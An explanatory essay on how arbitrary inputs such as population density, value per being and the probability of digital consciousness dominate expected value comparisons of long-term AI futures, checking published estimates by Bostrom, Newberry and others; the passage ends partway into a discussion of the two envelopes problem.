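# How arbitrary parameter choices drive expected value comparisons of AI futures

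## What goes into an expected value estimate of an AI future?

Expected value is the sum, over possible outcomes, of each outcome's probability times its value. A raffle ticket with one chance in a hundred of winning $500 has an expected value of $5. Insurers calculate expected values for fires and car crashes, which they have seen many times. Some people who work on AI strategy, the question of which paths for artificial intelligence to encourage and which to prevent, use expected value to compare entire futures, such as one in which humans settle other planets and one in which computers run vast numbers of minds. Because nobody has seen either outcome, the analyst has to supply the probabilities, the populations and the worth of each life. The result is a Fermi estimate, a rough figure made by multiplying several guesses.

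The method is named after the physicist Enrico Fermi, and it works well on ordinary questions. To estimate how many piano tuners work in Chicago, one multiplies the number of pianos by the number of tunings each needs in a year, then divides by the number of tunings one person can do in a year. Some guesses are too high and others too low, so the errors partly cancel. With nine independent factors, each typically wrong by a factor of two, the answer is typically wrong by a factor of about eight. Estimates of AI futures have the same form but are less reliable, because a single factor can be uncertain by a million-fold or a trillion-fold. Analysts measure such gaps in orders of magnitude, or factors of ten, so 1,000 and 1,000,000 are three orders of magnitude apart.

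Many of these estimates come out of the debate about longtermism, which Tarsney describes in *The epistemic challenge to longtermism* as the view that the possible effects of our actions on the very long-run future mainly determine what we ought to do. In *The case for strong longtermism*, Greaves and MacAskill (2021) defend a version on which impact on the far future is the most important feature of our actions today. Their main argument for it is an expected value calculation.

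Much longtermist work concerns existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or a permanent loss of most of the value the future could have had. In *Shaping humanity's longterm trajectory*, Toby Ord explains this focus by noting that such a catastrophe could happen in our time, would be irreversible, and could be prevented, so the expected value of reducing the risk grows in proportion to the value of everything the future might hold. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) reports that many longtermists name AI as the leading source of existential risk this century. It adds that doubts about how likely these speculative threats are may make work on poverty, global health or climate change look relatively more attractive.

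Estimates can also count AIs as part of the future population. A digital mind is a mind that runs on a computer and whose welfare may count morally. *Futures with Digital Minds* (Caviola and Saad, 2025) surveyed 67 experts, and the median respondent gave a 90% probability that computer systems capable of subjective experience are possible in principle. Caviola and Saad warn that the sample probably leaned towards people who already took the idea seriously. Digital minds could live in places where humans cannot, and might turn energy into conscious life more efficiently, so a future that includes them can have a far larger population.

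### Adamczewski's formula

Informal arguments about the value of the future often use two numbers, the value of humanity reaching its full potential and the chance of surviving to reach it. Adamczewski (2017), in *The expected value of the long-term future*, set out a formula with more parts. The manuscript carries the author's earlier name, Sittler (2018), and its treatment of extinction risk starts from an unpublished draft by Ord. It divides the future into equal periods, for instance centuries, and numbers them t = 1, 2, 3 and so on. The expected value of the future is then

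V = Σ P(t) × N(t) × Q(t)

where the sum runs over all periods. P(t) is the probability that civilisation lasts to period t. N(t) is the expected number of morally relevant beings in that period if civilisation gets that far, and Q(t) is the expected mean moral value of their lives during it.

If the risk of extinction is r in every century, the probabilities P(t) add up to (1 − r)/r, which is the expected number of centuries to come. A risk of 50% gives one century, 1% gives 99, and one in a million gives about a million. If the population stays at 10 billion and each life has a value of 1 per century, the 1% risk makes V equal to 99 times 10 billion, or roughly 10^12.

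The formula also distinguishes between outcomes that the term "existential catastrophe" groups together. Extinction lowers P(t). A permanent tyranny may leave P(t) unchanged but lower Q(t), perhaps below zero. A civilisation that never leaves Earth has a relatively low N(t).

Modellers usually derive N(t) from other quantities. They may multiply the number of stars that a civilisation settles by a population density, the number of beings the model assumes per star, planet or unit of energy. Or they may start from energy or matter and apply a conversion rate, which is the number of beings, or the amount of welfare, that each unit can support. Value per being, the moral value a model gives to one being's life relative to a human life, enters through Q(t). A conversion rate in units of welfare already includes Q(t), so anyone who then multiplies by value per being counts that value twice.

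In *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds*, Shiller (2026), of the research group Rethink Priorities, does a near-term version of the conversion, using computing power instead of energy. Shiller multiplies the world's AI chip capacity by the share used for digital minds, then divides by the amount one mind needs. In the moderate scenario for 2045, the chips can perform about 3.13 × 10^25 operations per second, and one share Shiller considers is 0.01%. That share supports 3.13 million minds if each needs as much computing as a human brain, estimated at 10^15 operations per second. It supports 2.24 billion if each needs only as much as the small language model Llama-2 7B, about 1.4 × 10^12. N also depends on what the modeller counts as a digital mind. Shiller counts systems with observable traits such as stable goals and a coherent personality, whether or not they feel anything, whereas Caviola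 and Saad's definition requires subjective experience.

The formula multiplies the expected number of beings by the expected mean value of their lives, which gives the correct expected value only if the two quantities are uncorrelated. A commenter from the Foundational Research Institute raised this problem under the forum post *The expected value of the long-term future*, noting that the quality of life in larger worlds ought to count for more. Take two equally likely futures, one with 10 beings whose lives are worth 1 each and one with 1,000 beings whose lives are worth −1 each. The average population is 505 and the average quality is zero, so the formula returns zero. The true expected value is half of 10 minus half of 1,000, which is −495. Adamczewski states the independence assumption and grants that advanced technology could raise N and Q together. Multiplying number by quality within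 each future, then adding the results weighted by probability, avoids the error.

### Four ways a parameter can be arbitrary

A parameter is a number that goes into a model, such as the number of persons per star. A parameter is arbitrary when evidence and argument leave several very different values defensible, so the modeller has to choose among them.

Greaves and MacAskill concede that nobody has firm data on how much good a given sum achieves when spent on AI safety, which aims to make AI systems do what people intend. They assume that an AI-driven catastrophe has at least a 0.1% chance of happening over the coming century, and that $1 billion of careful spending would have at least a 1% chance of averting a catastrophe that would otherwise occur. Expert surveys give some support to the first figure, but the second is a judgement.

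For other parameters, several values remain defensible even though there is plenty of evidence. Shiller, for example, has two yardsticks for a mind, the human brain and the small language model. One can argue for either, and measuring them more exactly would not settle which to use.

An estimate can also use a round number for a value that nobody has worked out. In a passage that Adamczewski quotes, the philosopher Nick Beckstead puts the chance that humanity survives for a billion years at 1% or more, while admitting that "choosing any specific number here would be arbitrary". Beckstead meant the 1% to be cautious. But a billion years is ten million centuries, and an extinction risk of one in a million per century would cut the chance of surviving them all to about 1 in 22,000, which is about 220 times lower than 1%. Adamczewski responds that the argument should be about what causes extinction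 risk and whether those causes ever run out, not about whether 1% sounds cautious or daring. Shiller similarly gives a range of 0.001% to 10%, four orders of magnitude, for the share of computing power that digital minds might receive, and admits that its limits "aren't particularly principled".

Other numbers express a moral judgement. Two modellers could agree on every fact about a digital mind and still disagree about how much its life counts beside a human one. They could even disagree about what Q measures. The commenter on *The expected value of the long-term future* observed that it could as easily be the average person's freedom, virtue or autonomy as their welfare. Part of the dispute over Q is factual, though. Caviola and Saad's experts reached no consensus on whether the welfare of digital minds will be positive or negative on balance, so even the sign of Q is uncertain.

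A single number can be arbitrary in several of these ways at once. Identifying which ones apply still matters, because better data can fill a gap in the evidence but cannot resolve a disagreement about values.

### Two invented futures

Suppose a modeller wants to know which of two futures contributes more to the overall expected value of the future. Biological humans settle other stars in Future A, which is likely, and tiny digital minds settle them in Future B, which is unlikely. All the numbers below are invented.

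| | Probability | Beings per star | Value per being | Expected value per star |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Future A | 0.9 | 10^11 | 1 | 9 × 10^10 |
| Future B | 0.001 | 10^23 | 10^-6 | 10^14 |
| Future B, lower value per being | 0.001 | 10^23 | 10^-10 | 10^10 |

If the value per being is 10^-6, so that a million digital minds count for as much as one human, B's expected value is about 1,100 times A's. If the modeller lowers that value to 10^-10, A's expected value is 9 times B's. The two are equal at 9 × 10^-10, where one human counts for as much as about 1.1 billion digital minds. It is hard to imagine an observation that would settle whether the value should be above or below that point.

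Multiplying numbers amounts to adding their orders of magnitude, so the two futures can be compared by addition. B is about 3 orders behind A on probability, 12 ahead on population and 6 behind on value per being, which puts its expected value about 3 orders ahead. Changing any one input against B by more than that lead reverses the ranking, as the four-order change in value per being did.

The input with the widest defensible range therefore usually determines the ranking, and estimating the other inputs more carefully helps little. If eight of the nine factors in a Fermi estimate are typically wrong by a factor of two and the ninth is typically wrong by six orders of magnitude, the product is typically wrong by about 6.06 orders. Knowing the other eight factors exactly would reduce that error only to 6 orders.

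Changing a probability within the ordinary range has little effect on an expected value estimate. Going from 0.1 to 0.9, which most people would call a complete change of mind, multiplies the result by nine, less than one order of magnitude. Making Future A certain would only reduce B's lead from a factor of 1,100 to 1,000. Greaves and MacAskill note that a 50% credence that there will be no future beings only halves the expected number, whereas a 1% credence in a future with ten thousand times as many beings multiplies it by a hundred. Very small probabilities can change the estimate much more, because they can shrink by many orders of magnitude. Future B's 0.001 could just as well be 10^-7, and then A's expected value would be nine times B's with every other input unchanged.

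Greaves and MacAskill's main estimate, which assumes 10^24 future beings, is that spending $100 on AI safety does as much good as saving a trillion lives. They also compute a deliberately pessimistic case, with 10^14 beings, a 0.001% chance of catastrophe and $1 billion removing only 0.001% of that risk. In that case $100 saves 0.001 lives, fewer than the 0.025 it saves through antimalarial bednets. The two estimates differ by fifteen orders of magnitude, with ten due to population, three to the effect of the spending and two to the probability of catastrophe. Lowering the population alone would still leave AI safety at 100 lives per $100, well ahead of bednets. Bednets come out ahead only when all three pessimistic values are combined. Greaves and MacAskill consider that combination unreasonable, though they call the issue contentious. Their reply has some force, because a parameter can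 be arbitrary over a wide range without every value in that range being equally believable.

An input that has the same value in both futures cancels out of their ratio, so only inputs that differ between the futures can reverse it. The table gives values per star and leaves out the number of stars. If both civilisations settle the same number of stars, whether a thousand or a billion, B's lead stays at 1,100 to 1. But if B's digital minds reached only one star for every ten thousand that A's humans reached, A would lead by about 9 to 1.

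The rule holds only if the shared input is positive. If the value of every life in both futures were multiplied by −1, the ratio would still be 1,100 to 1, but B would be the worse future by that factor. The rule also applies only when both futures share the input. Greaves and MacAskill compare AI safety with bednets that save lives now, and the number of future beings enters only the AI safety estimate, so it does not cancel out.

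## How many beings could the future hold?

Published estimates of the number of future lives range from about 10^13 to 10^58, including Greaves and MacAskill's 10^24. Each is the product of the number of places settled, the population density, and the number of lifetimes that fit into the period. Astronomers can say roughly how many stars are within reach and how long they will shine, but population density is mostly the modeller's choice.

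### Bostrom's lower bounds

The philosopher Nick Bostrom estimates that 10^16 human lives are possible if humanity never leaves Earth. He assumes that the planet stays habitable for another billion years, or ten million centuries, and supports a billion people at a time, each of whom lives for a century.

Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014; passage also on LessWrong as *Nick Bostrom how big is the cosmic endowment*) extends the calculation to other stars. Because the universe is expanding, the number of stars humanity could settle depends on how fast its probes travel. Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn (2020), in *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI*, put the number at 10^18 to 10^20. If one star in ten has a habitable planet, and each such planet holds a billion people for a billion years, then 10^20 stars give 10^19 planets with 10^16 hundred-year lives each, or 10^35 lives. With 10^18 stars,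 the total is 10^33.

The digital figure starts from energy instead of planets. Bostrom imagines a Dyson sphere around each star, a system of solar collectors that captures most of its light, and spends the power on computing close to the Landauer limit. That limit is the least energy that erasing one bit of information can cost, and it is proportional to temperature. At 300 kelvin, a warm day on Earth, the figure in Centauri Dreams' *A Black Cloud of Computation* (2021) works out at 3.5 × 10^20 bit operations per joule. The Sun's output of 3.83 × 10^26 watts would therefore pay for about 10^47 operations per second. The remaining steps are:

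- 10^47 operations per second per star, times 10^20 stars, is 10^67 per second.
- Stars that shine for 10^18 seconds, about 32 billion years, bring the total to 10^85 operations.
- Bostrom budgets 10^18 operations per second for emulating one human brain, and so about 10^27 for a life of 100 years.
- 10^85 divided by 10^27 is 10^58 lives.

The digital total exceeds the biological one by 23 orders of magnitude, and 20 of those come from the number of beings per star. Dividing 10^47 operations per second by the 10^18 each emulation needs gives 10^29 emulations around each star at any moment, compared with a billion people in the biological estimate. The digital estimate also uses every star instead of one in ten, which adds another order, and a longer period, which adds about one and a half. The last half order comes from rounding, because a century at 10^18 operations per second takes 3 ×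 10^27 operations, which was rounded down to 10^27.

Bostrom presents 10^58 as a minimum for what a civilisation could create, but this assumes that it builds the spheres, meets no rivals and spends the power on human emulations. One commenter under the LessWrong copy points out that expanding alien civilisations might limit humanity's expansion, and someone replying suggests dividing the estimate by 1,000, which would still leave 10^55. Doubts about population density can reduce the estimate far more.

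### Newberry's scenarios

*How many lives does the future hold?* (Newberry 2021), a report written for the Global Priorities Institute at Oxford, estimates how many people we should expect to exist rather than how many could exist. It considers four scenarios of increasing size and then adds digital minds.

The age of our species suggests that humanity would last at least another 87,000 years on Earth if natural hazards were the only danger, and mammal species typically last one to ten million years. Newberry uses a million years, or 10,000 centuries. Human-made risks could end humanity much sooner, but it might last a billion years if it learned to protect itself, and a 0.1% chance of that would alone add a million years to the expected duration. For population, Newberry assumes a constant 11 billion people, the United Nations projection for 2100, though IHME's *Health forecasting* projects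 8.79 billion and falling for the same year. Multiplying population by duration gives 1.1 × 10^14 lives. Another of Newberry's Earth estimates, based on the frequency of mass extinctions, gives 10^16. This equals Bostrom's total because it assumes ten times as many people over a tenth of the time.

Newberry's estimate for the Solar System scales up Earth's population in proportion to the available sunlight. The Sun puts out about two billion times the power that reaches Earth, which Newberry treats as the power that sustains life here. Multiplying 11 billion people by two billion gives roughly 2 × 10^19. Newberry assumes that such a civilisation could last anywhere from a million to five billion years, with every duration equally likely, so the average is 2.5 billion years, or 25 million centuries. That gives 5 × 10^26 lives, which Newberry rounds to 10^27.

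Newberry assumes that each digital mind needs about 20 watts, as much power as a human brain, and that 1% of the Sun's output is available to them. That 1% is 3.8 × 10^24 watts, enough for 1.9 × 10^23 minds, which the report gives as around 10^23.

Newberry multiplies the figures per star by the Milky Way's 10^11 stars to get figures for the galaxy, and then by the number of galaxies in the affectable universe, the part we could ever influence. The arithmetic is correct for the digital figures but not for the biological ones. Multiplying 2 × 10^19 people per star by 10^11 stars gives 2 × 10^30, but Newberry's report has 10^25.

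| | Biological lives per century, as printed | Biological, recomputed | Digital lives per century, as printed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earth | 10^10 | 1.1 × 10^10 | 10^14 |
| Solar System | 10^19 | 2 × 10^19 | 10^23 |
| Milky Way | 10^25 | 2 × 10^30 | 10^34 |
| Affectable universe | 10^35 | 8 × 10^39 | 10^44 |

After the correction, digital minds outnumber biological people by a factor of about 10^4 at every scale, as expected, since Newberry multiplies both by the same numbers of stars and galaxies. In the printed figures, the factor jumps from 10^4 for the Solar System to 10^9 for the Milky Way. The error makes the biological future look smaller than Newberry's assumptions imply, so it does not make the report's conclusion look stronger.

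Newberry calls the report a working draft that probably contains errors, and the text and tables disagree in several other places. A Milky Way civilisation lasts 2.5 trillion years in one part of the text, but the section on the affectable universe puts the same duration at 50 trillion. A Solar System civilisation lasts 25 million centuries in the text, but in the table it lasts 10^8 centuries if biological and 10^7 if digital. An even spread of up to 20 billion galaxies would average 10 billion, yet Newberry uses 4 billion in one calculation and 8 billion in another. For digital minds on Earth, Newberry uses 20 watts per mind and 1,730 terawatts of sunlight in the text, but the printed answer of 140 trillion minds comes from a footnote that uses 12 watts and 170,000 terawatts. With the text's figures, 1% of the sunlight would support fewer than a trillion minds. None of these mismatches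 changes a total by much more than a factor of 100.

Newberry's headline estimate is that the future will hold about 10^30 lives in expectation, but the credences behind it are not listed. The largest scenario in the table, digital minds across the affectable universe, holds 10^54 lives, so an expected total of 10^30 requires a credence of no more than 10^-24 in that scenario. Yet Newberry also argues that it would be "unduly sceptical to believe that intergalactic travel is close to impossible". Anyone who accepts both that argument and the table should expect far more than 10^30 lives.

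Greaves and MacAskill take six rows of Newberry's table, including the mistaken 10^25. They calculate that a 0.01% credence in biological humans filling the Milky Way adds at least 10^32 to the expected number of future beings. With the corrected density, it adds about 2 × 10^37. Their main estimate, 10^24, is a minimum they think any reasonable person should accept, and a 0.1% credence in the biological Solar System scenario is enough to reach it. Their low estimate, 10^18, corresponds to a credence of one in a billion in the same scenario. Their restricted estimate, 10^14, covers Earth alone. The choice among the three therefore depends mostly on how likely the reader thinks it is that people will fill the Solar System.

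Settling planets might not be enough to reach 10^24 lives. Greaves and MacAskill mention more than 250 million rocky planets in the habitable zones of the Milky Way, each able to support trillions of lives. At one trillion each, the total would be 2.5 × 10^20, well short of that number. The total would pass 10^24 if every planet matched Earth's 11 billion people per century for a billion years, or if people also lived in artificial habitats powered by starlight.

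### The "extremely conservative reader"

Newberry ends with a sceptic who gives no chance at all to settling the Milky Way or anything beyond it, and one chance in 10,000 to settling the Solar System. This reader expects digital minds to receive a trillionth of humanity's resources, and assumes that those resources support a billion times as many digital lives as biological ones. Newberry reports that even this reader should expect 10^28 future lives. The printed inputs give much less:

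- Biological lives in the Solar System: 10^-4 × 10^27 = 10^23.
- Digital lives in the Solar System: 10^23 × 10^-12 × 10^9 = 10^20.
- Lives on Earth: between 10^13 and 10^16, depending on the duration.

The total is about 10^23, five orders of magnitude below the printed answer. The report does not explain the difference. A digital share of 10^-4 instead of 10^-12 would produce 10^28, so one wrong entry could be responsible. The simulation method could be another explanation. Newberry's outputs come from Guesstimate, a website for spreadsheets whose cells can hold ranges instead of single numbers, and a few very high draws can pull the average of such a simulation far above the product of the central guesses. The printed inputs are not enough to determine whether either explanation is right.

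The efficiency of 10^9 looks like a result of the Milky Way error, since the Solar System rows imply only 10^4. Correcting it barely changes the total, because digital lives already made up only a thousandth of it. Almost all of the total comes from one product, a credence of 10^-4 multiplied by 10^27 lives.

A total of 10^23 is still a trillion times the number of people who have ever lived, so Newberry's broad conclusion holds. It is less clear that one chance in 10,000 is extremely conservative. Newberry supports the scenario by pointing to uncrewed probes and plans for settling Mars, but grants that it requires much more. In the scenario, 20 quintillion people live off all of the Sun's light for 2.5 billion years. Someone could be nearly certain that there will be a town on Mars and still give this scenario a credence far below 10^-4. The Solar System would stop dominating the sceptic's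 total only at a credence of about 10^-13, where it contributes no more than the 10^14 lives on Earth.

Newberry also considers the Doomsday Argument, which casts doubt on all of these totals. About 100 billion people have lived so far. If your place in the order of births is like a random draw from everyone who will ever live, there is a 90% chance that you are not among the first tenth, in which case the total will be less than a trillion. Newberry replies that this reasoning is contested and that a rival principle, the Self-Indication Assumption, exactly cancels it. Under that assumption, your own existence is evidence for a world with more observers. Newberry adds that the Doomsday Argument gives at most a starting point, which other evidence should revise. Even at face value, it makes the chance of a total above N shrink only in proportion to 1/N, so slowly that the expected number of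 people is infinite. This last reply matters only to those who decide by expected value, since the most likely future would still be short.

### Persons per star

The table compares the population densities and shows how much starlight would be available to each being if every star shone like the Sun. It includes the figure of 10^11 persons per star from a spreadsheet by the researcher Michael Dickens, and a figure from *Cosmic endowment*, an entry in Arbital, an online reference work on AI alignment.

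| Estimate | Beings per star | Starlight per being, in watts |
|---|---|---|
| Bostrom, biological | 10^9 | 4 × 10^17 |
| Dickens | 10^11 | 4 × 10^15 |
| Newberry, biological | 2 × 10^19 | 2 × 10^7 |
| Newberry, digital | 10^23 | 4,000 |
| Arbital, digital | 10^25 | 40 |
| Bostrom, digital | 10^29 | 0.004 |

Bostrom's figure of one billion people is for one lightly settled planet, and it applies only to the one star in ten that has such a planet. Bostrom notes that building extra planets or packing people more densely would raise the figure by at least a couple of orders of magnitude, enough to reach Dickens's. Newberry's figure is ten orders of magnitude higher than Bostrom's biological one because Newberry starts from 11 billion people instead of one billion, and then assumes they can use all of the star's light instead of the sliver that falls on one planet.

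Newberry's calculation gives each biological person about 19 million watts of sunlight, which is an equal share of all the light that reaches Earth, including what falls on oceans and deserts. A digital mind gets 20 watts, about a million times less. The digital population is only 10,000 times larger because Newberry allots digital minds 1% of the Sun's output and biological people all of it. A biological civilisation that wasted less light could close much of that population gap.

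Bostrom's estimate for digital minds is another six orders of magnitude higher than Newberry's. Two come from using all the light instead of 1%, and most of the rest come from assuming much more efficient computers, which run an emulation on about 0.003 watts. Arbital's figure lies between the two because it assumes 10^42 operations per second per star, a hundred-thousandth of Bostrom's number. The Arbital entry also assumes that a human-like mind needs 10^16 operations per second, which would give 10^26 minds per star, ten times the entry's own figure.

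Some of these figures count beings alive at one time, while Newberry counts lives per century. The two are the same only if a life lasts a century, which Bostrom states and Newberry implies by turning a population of 11 billion into 11 billion lives per century. The assumption is less reliable for digital minds, because an emulation that ran a thousand times faster than a brain would live through a subjective century in about five weeks. Bostrom's total counts the operations in a whole life, so it does not depend on speed, but a figure based on watts does, since a faster mind would use more power but also finish its life sooner.

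### Which inputs come from physics?

The Sun's output is known to within a few per cent, and the number of reachable stars to within about two orders of magnitude. The Landauer limit is also well established, but using it to estimate the number of minds requires several assumptions.

One of these is the computer's temperature. *The Dyson Minds 2025 Workshop* (2026) gives a plausible range for Dyson spheres of roughly 100 to 3,000 kelvin, and the coldest would allow about 30 times as many operations per joule as the hottest. The forum post *The theoretical computational limit of the Solar System* assumes 2.73 kelvin, the temperature of the cosmic background radiation, and calculates 1.47 × 10^49 bits per second from the Sun, about a hundred times the figure at 300 kelvin. But cold surfaces radiate heat very slowly, so a cold sphere has to be enormous. Wright (2023), in *Application of the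 Thermodynamics of Radiation to Dyson Spheres as Work Extractors*, finds that small, hot spheres generally make the best use of a given mass. Wright also finds little or no benefit in nesting spheres to reuse the waste heat, a design known as a Matrioshka brain.

How much computation a human-like mind needs is much less certain. *Probability and consequences of living inside a computer simulation* (2020) cites estimates for the human brain of 10^14 to 10^16 operations per second. Shiller's 2026 figure of 10^15 is in the middle of that range, and Bostrom's 10^18 is well above it. Replacing Bostrom's figure with Shiller's would raise the estimate from 10^58 lives to 10^61. If a system the size of Shiller's small language model, at 1.4 × 10^12 operations per second, counted as a mind, the total would be nearly 10^64.

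These conversions treat bit operations and arithmetic operations as equivalent. On real hardware, a single multiplication takes many bit operations, so the number of minds at the Landauer limit is too high by that factor unless the brain estimate is also too high. Newberry's 20-watt figure avoids this problem because it doesn't rely on counting operations, and at least one kind of mind is known to run on that much power. Still, engineers might not match the brain's efficiency, or they might exceed it. At the Landauer limit and 300 kelvin, 10^15 bit operations per second would take about three millionths of a watt.

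The share of a star's energy that goes to minds depends on engineering and on what future people or AIs want. By Wright's rough count, humanity has put about 0.1 square kilometres of solar panels into orbit, enough to intercept 10^-19 of the Sun's light. Newberry's 1% is 17 orders of magnitude more. A shell one centimetre thick at Earth's distance from the Sun would need about one Earth mass of material. None of this rules out a Dyson sphere, and Epoch AI's *The missing half of AI futurism debates* (2026) argues for thinking harder about what building one would take. A civilisation with that much power might also use most of it for things other than minds.

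There is no data on the digital share, the fraction of resources that supports digital minds instead of biological people. If the same resources can support 10,000 times as many digital minds as biological people, digital minds are the majority once they receive more than about one part in 10,000. Newberry treats the arrival of digital minds as independent of how far humanity spreads, but acknowledges that they would make space settlement easier. If digital minds and wide settlement tend to occur together, the expected number of lives is higher than in the model, because the largest settled regions are more likely to hold the densest populations.

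Timing could matter more than all of these. The universe is cooling, and a joule of energy can power more computation in colder surroundings. Sandberg, Armstrong and Cirkovic calculate that a civilisation which stored its energy and waited could do up to 10^30 times as much computation. If the whole gain applied to Bostrom's figure, 10^58 lives would become 10^88, with the same assumptions about stars and minds.

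## How much is each being worth?

To turn a count of future lives into an estimate of value, a modeller must decide what each life is worth. For a digital mind, modellers usually multiply four inputs: the probability that minds of its kind have experiences at all, the intensity of those experiences compared with a human's, the amount of subjective time that fits into a calendar year, and how good or bad the life is on balance. Suppose a modeller gives one kind of mind a 10% chance of being conscious, a tenth of human intensity, a thousand subjective years per calendar year, and a life as good on balance as a typical human's. Running it for a calendar year is then worth 0.1 × 0.1 × 1,000, or 10 human years. If the intensity is 10^-4 instead, the same calendar year is worth less than four human days.

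### Consciousness and intensity

Researchers have focused mostly on the first input. Caviola and Saad's median respondent gave a 20% chance that digital minds would exist by 2030, 50% by 2050 and 65% by 2100. *The Sentience Readiness Index* (2026) cites a larger survey of 582 AI researchers and 838 members of the US public, whose median estimates of the chance of AI with subjective experience by 2034 were 25% to 30%. *We Built a Mirror and Mistook It for a Mind* (2026) describes a 2026 survey by Passos-Ferreira and Chalmers in which 6% of respondents said that some current AI systems are conscious and 39% said that some future ones will be. The form had no option for the undecided, so someone who thought conscious future AI was 45% likely might have left the item blank.

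Shiller, Duffy and colleagues (2026), in *Initial results of the Digital Consciousness Model*, try to estimate the probability that a system is conscious from evidence. Experts judge how likely the system is to have each of 206 observable properties, such as an internal representation of itself. Those judgements raise or lower the probability that it has broader features, such as self-modelling or biological similarity. Thirteen "stances" on consciousness, some scientific theories and some informal outlooks, differ on which features matter. The model starts each stance from a prior, updates it on the evidence, and averages the results, weighting each stance by how plausible a small group of experts found it. The evidence counted against consciousness in the language models of 2024, though much less than in ELIZA, a simple early chatbot, and strongly favoured consciousness in chickens. Shiller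 and colleagues urge particular caution about the probabilities themselves. *AI and Consciousness* (2026) goes further and argues that science cannot currently answer whether AI systems are conscious.

Most of this disagreement has little effect on an expected value estimate. Raising the probability from 20% to 90% multiplies the result by 4.5. *AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment* (2025) cites Sebo and Long, who would extend moral consideration to an AI system at a threshold of one in 1,000. Even that is only three orders of magnitude below certainty. The exception is a reader who thinks only living tissue can be conscious and therefore gives a probability of 10^-10 or lower.

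There is far less evidence about intensity. Fischer and Sebo (2023), in *Intersubstrate Welfare Comparisons*, point out that doctors can ask two patients to rate their pain from 1 to 10, and that biologists comparing a dog with a human can draw on shared anatomy and ancestry. A human and a silicon-based mind share neither anatomy nor ancestry. Defining every being's worst state as −1 and its best as 1 would assume that all beings have equal capacities for welfare, which is the point in question. Fischer and Sebo are still cautiously optimistic, partly because a rough comparison may be good enough when one side has far more at stake. According to *Welfare comparisons within and across species*, the difficulty also arises between members of one species and even within one individual.

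Shiller's forecast of digital populations includes a weight for how "minded" a system is. To calculate it, Shiller scores five traits from 1 to 3, adds the scores and squares the total. Totals range from 5 to 15, so the most minded system counts nine times as much as the least. Shiller uses a square because the traits reinforce each other. A fourth power would reflect the same idea but raise the ratio to 81.

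The theory of welfare matters too. The welfare of a system with strong desires but no experiences is zero if only pleasure and pain count, but could be large if satisfying desires counts. Caviola and Saad's median respondent gave a 10% chance that a computer system without experience could have welfare.

### Super-beneficiaries

Shulman and Bostrom (2020), in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, argue that some digital minds could get far more welfare than humans out of the same resources. They call such minds super-beneficiaries and describe nine ways they could arise. Some involve using fewer resources per mind. For example, if the energy that keeps one human alive for a month could run ten digital minds for a year, it would support 120 times as much life. Others involve better experiences. A designer could leave out the boredom and tolerance that wear down human pleasures, or create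 pleasures more intense than any human brain can produce. On theories that equate welfare with satisfied preferences, a designer could build minds with preferences that are trivially easy to satisfy, such as for at least fourteen stars to exist.

They argue that there are many routes, that different routes suit different theories of welfare, and that only one has to succeed. They do not claim that every route will work.

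Speed is the easiest factor to double count. Shulman and Bostrom expect digital minds to think thousands and perhaps millions of times faster than humans, so that one calendar year would contain thousands of subjective years. But they add that running a mind twice as fast takes roughly twice the hardware, at least until speeds approach the limits of the technology. A mind that runs a thousand times faster therefore has a thousand times the value per being but about the same value per joule. Bostrom's total of 10^58 lives does not depend on speed, so multiplying it by a speed factor would count the same experience twice.

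Suppose a mind's welfare is proportional to the resources it uses, raised to some power. If the power is below 1, a fixed supply of resources produces the most welfare when it supports a vast number of tiny minds. If the power is above 1, a few giant minds are best. With a power of 0.5, minds a millionth the size of a human one produce 1,000 times as much welfare as human-sized minds using the same total resources. With a power of 1.5, minds a million times larger than a human one produce the same gain. Shulman and Bostrom observe that it would be quite a coincidence if human-sized minds were the most efficient. This is a good reason to doubt that human size is optimal, but it doesn't tell a modeller which power to use, and that choice changes the value of a future by orders of magnitude.

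Caviola and Saad asked what share of all digital welfare, ten years after the first digital mind, would belong to minds with more than 1,000 times a human's capacity for welfare. The most common answer was zero and the median was 7.5%. Respondents doubted that anyone would have a commercial reason to build such minds, and some suspected that welfare levels off as minds grow. Neither doubt counts for much against Shulman and Bostrom, who are writing about mature technology, not its first decade. Some respondents also raised a deeper objection, that "1,000 times a human's welfare" may not mean anything. Shulman and Bostrom concede a version of this for preferences. Multiplying all of an agent's utilities by ten changes none of its choices, so we cannot tell from choices alone whether one agent wants something more strongly than another does.

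Other critics accept the comparison but deny that it gives us a reason to act. On a strict person-affecting view, morality concerns the people who exist, and nobody has a duty to create happy new beings. Shulman and Bostrom reply that this view would also remove any reason to limit climate change for the sake of future generations, an implication few people accept. They also don't conclude that humans should hand everything over. If super-beneficiaries received 99.99% of resources and humans 0.01%, the outcome would be about 99.99% as good as possible judged by total welfare. It might also be more than 90% as good as possible for humans, because total resources would be so much larger than today's wealth.

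### Do digital minds outweigh everyone else?

In 2026, some effective altruists, people who try to do as much good as they can with their money and careers, made a bolder argument. Its premises are that digital minds need few resources to run, that space offers enormous amounts of energy to run them, and that designers can give them better lives than evolution gave us. Its conclusion is that nearly all expected welfare is digital, even for someone who thinks digital minds will probably never exist.

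The claim that digital minds dominate "even at 1%" credence is much more robust under some published population figures than others. Bostrom's totals are 10^58 digital lives and 10^35 biological ones. If each life has equal value, digital minds lead at any credence above 10^-23, and nearly every sceptic's credence is higher than that. With Newberry's densities, once corrected, digital minds outnumber biological people by only about 10^4. A 1% credence then leaves them ahead by a factor of 100, and valuing each digital life at a hundredth of a human one eliminates that lead.

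The same reasoning can also lead to conclusions that most of its supporters don't want. In *Two envelopes problem for brain size and moral uncertainty*, Brian Tomasik takes seriously the idea that simple physical processes might matter morally because they are so numerous. The Sun contains roughly 10^57 atoms, and Bostrom's estimate allows 10^29 emulated humans around each star. If an atom's expected worth were more than 10^-28 of an emulation's, the atoms would outweigh the emulations. A defender can reply that the credence in suffering atoms should be lower still, but a sceptic about digital minds can say the same about emulations. The dispute is then about how small a credence can reasonably be, and population figures can't settle that.

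Someone who sees no value in creating happy lives can still accept part of the argument, because digital minds that will exist anyway could suffer or flourish. Defenders add that anyone unsure whether creating happy beings is good or neutral should treat it as good in expectation. This reasoning averages across moral theories as if they shared a unit of value.

### The two envelopes problem

In the original puzzle, one envelope contains twice as much money as the other. You pick one at random and call the amount inside it M. The other holds either half of M or twice M, with equal probability, so it seems that it's worth 1.25M on average and that you should switch. But by the same argument, you should then switch back. The mistake is that M stands for different sums in the two cases. If the envelopes hold $10 and $20, switching either gains $10 or loses $10, and the average gain is zero.

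Moral weights produce a similar reversal. Suppose that a digital mind is worth either 0.01 or 100 humans, with equal probability.

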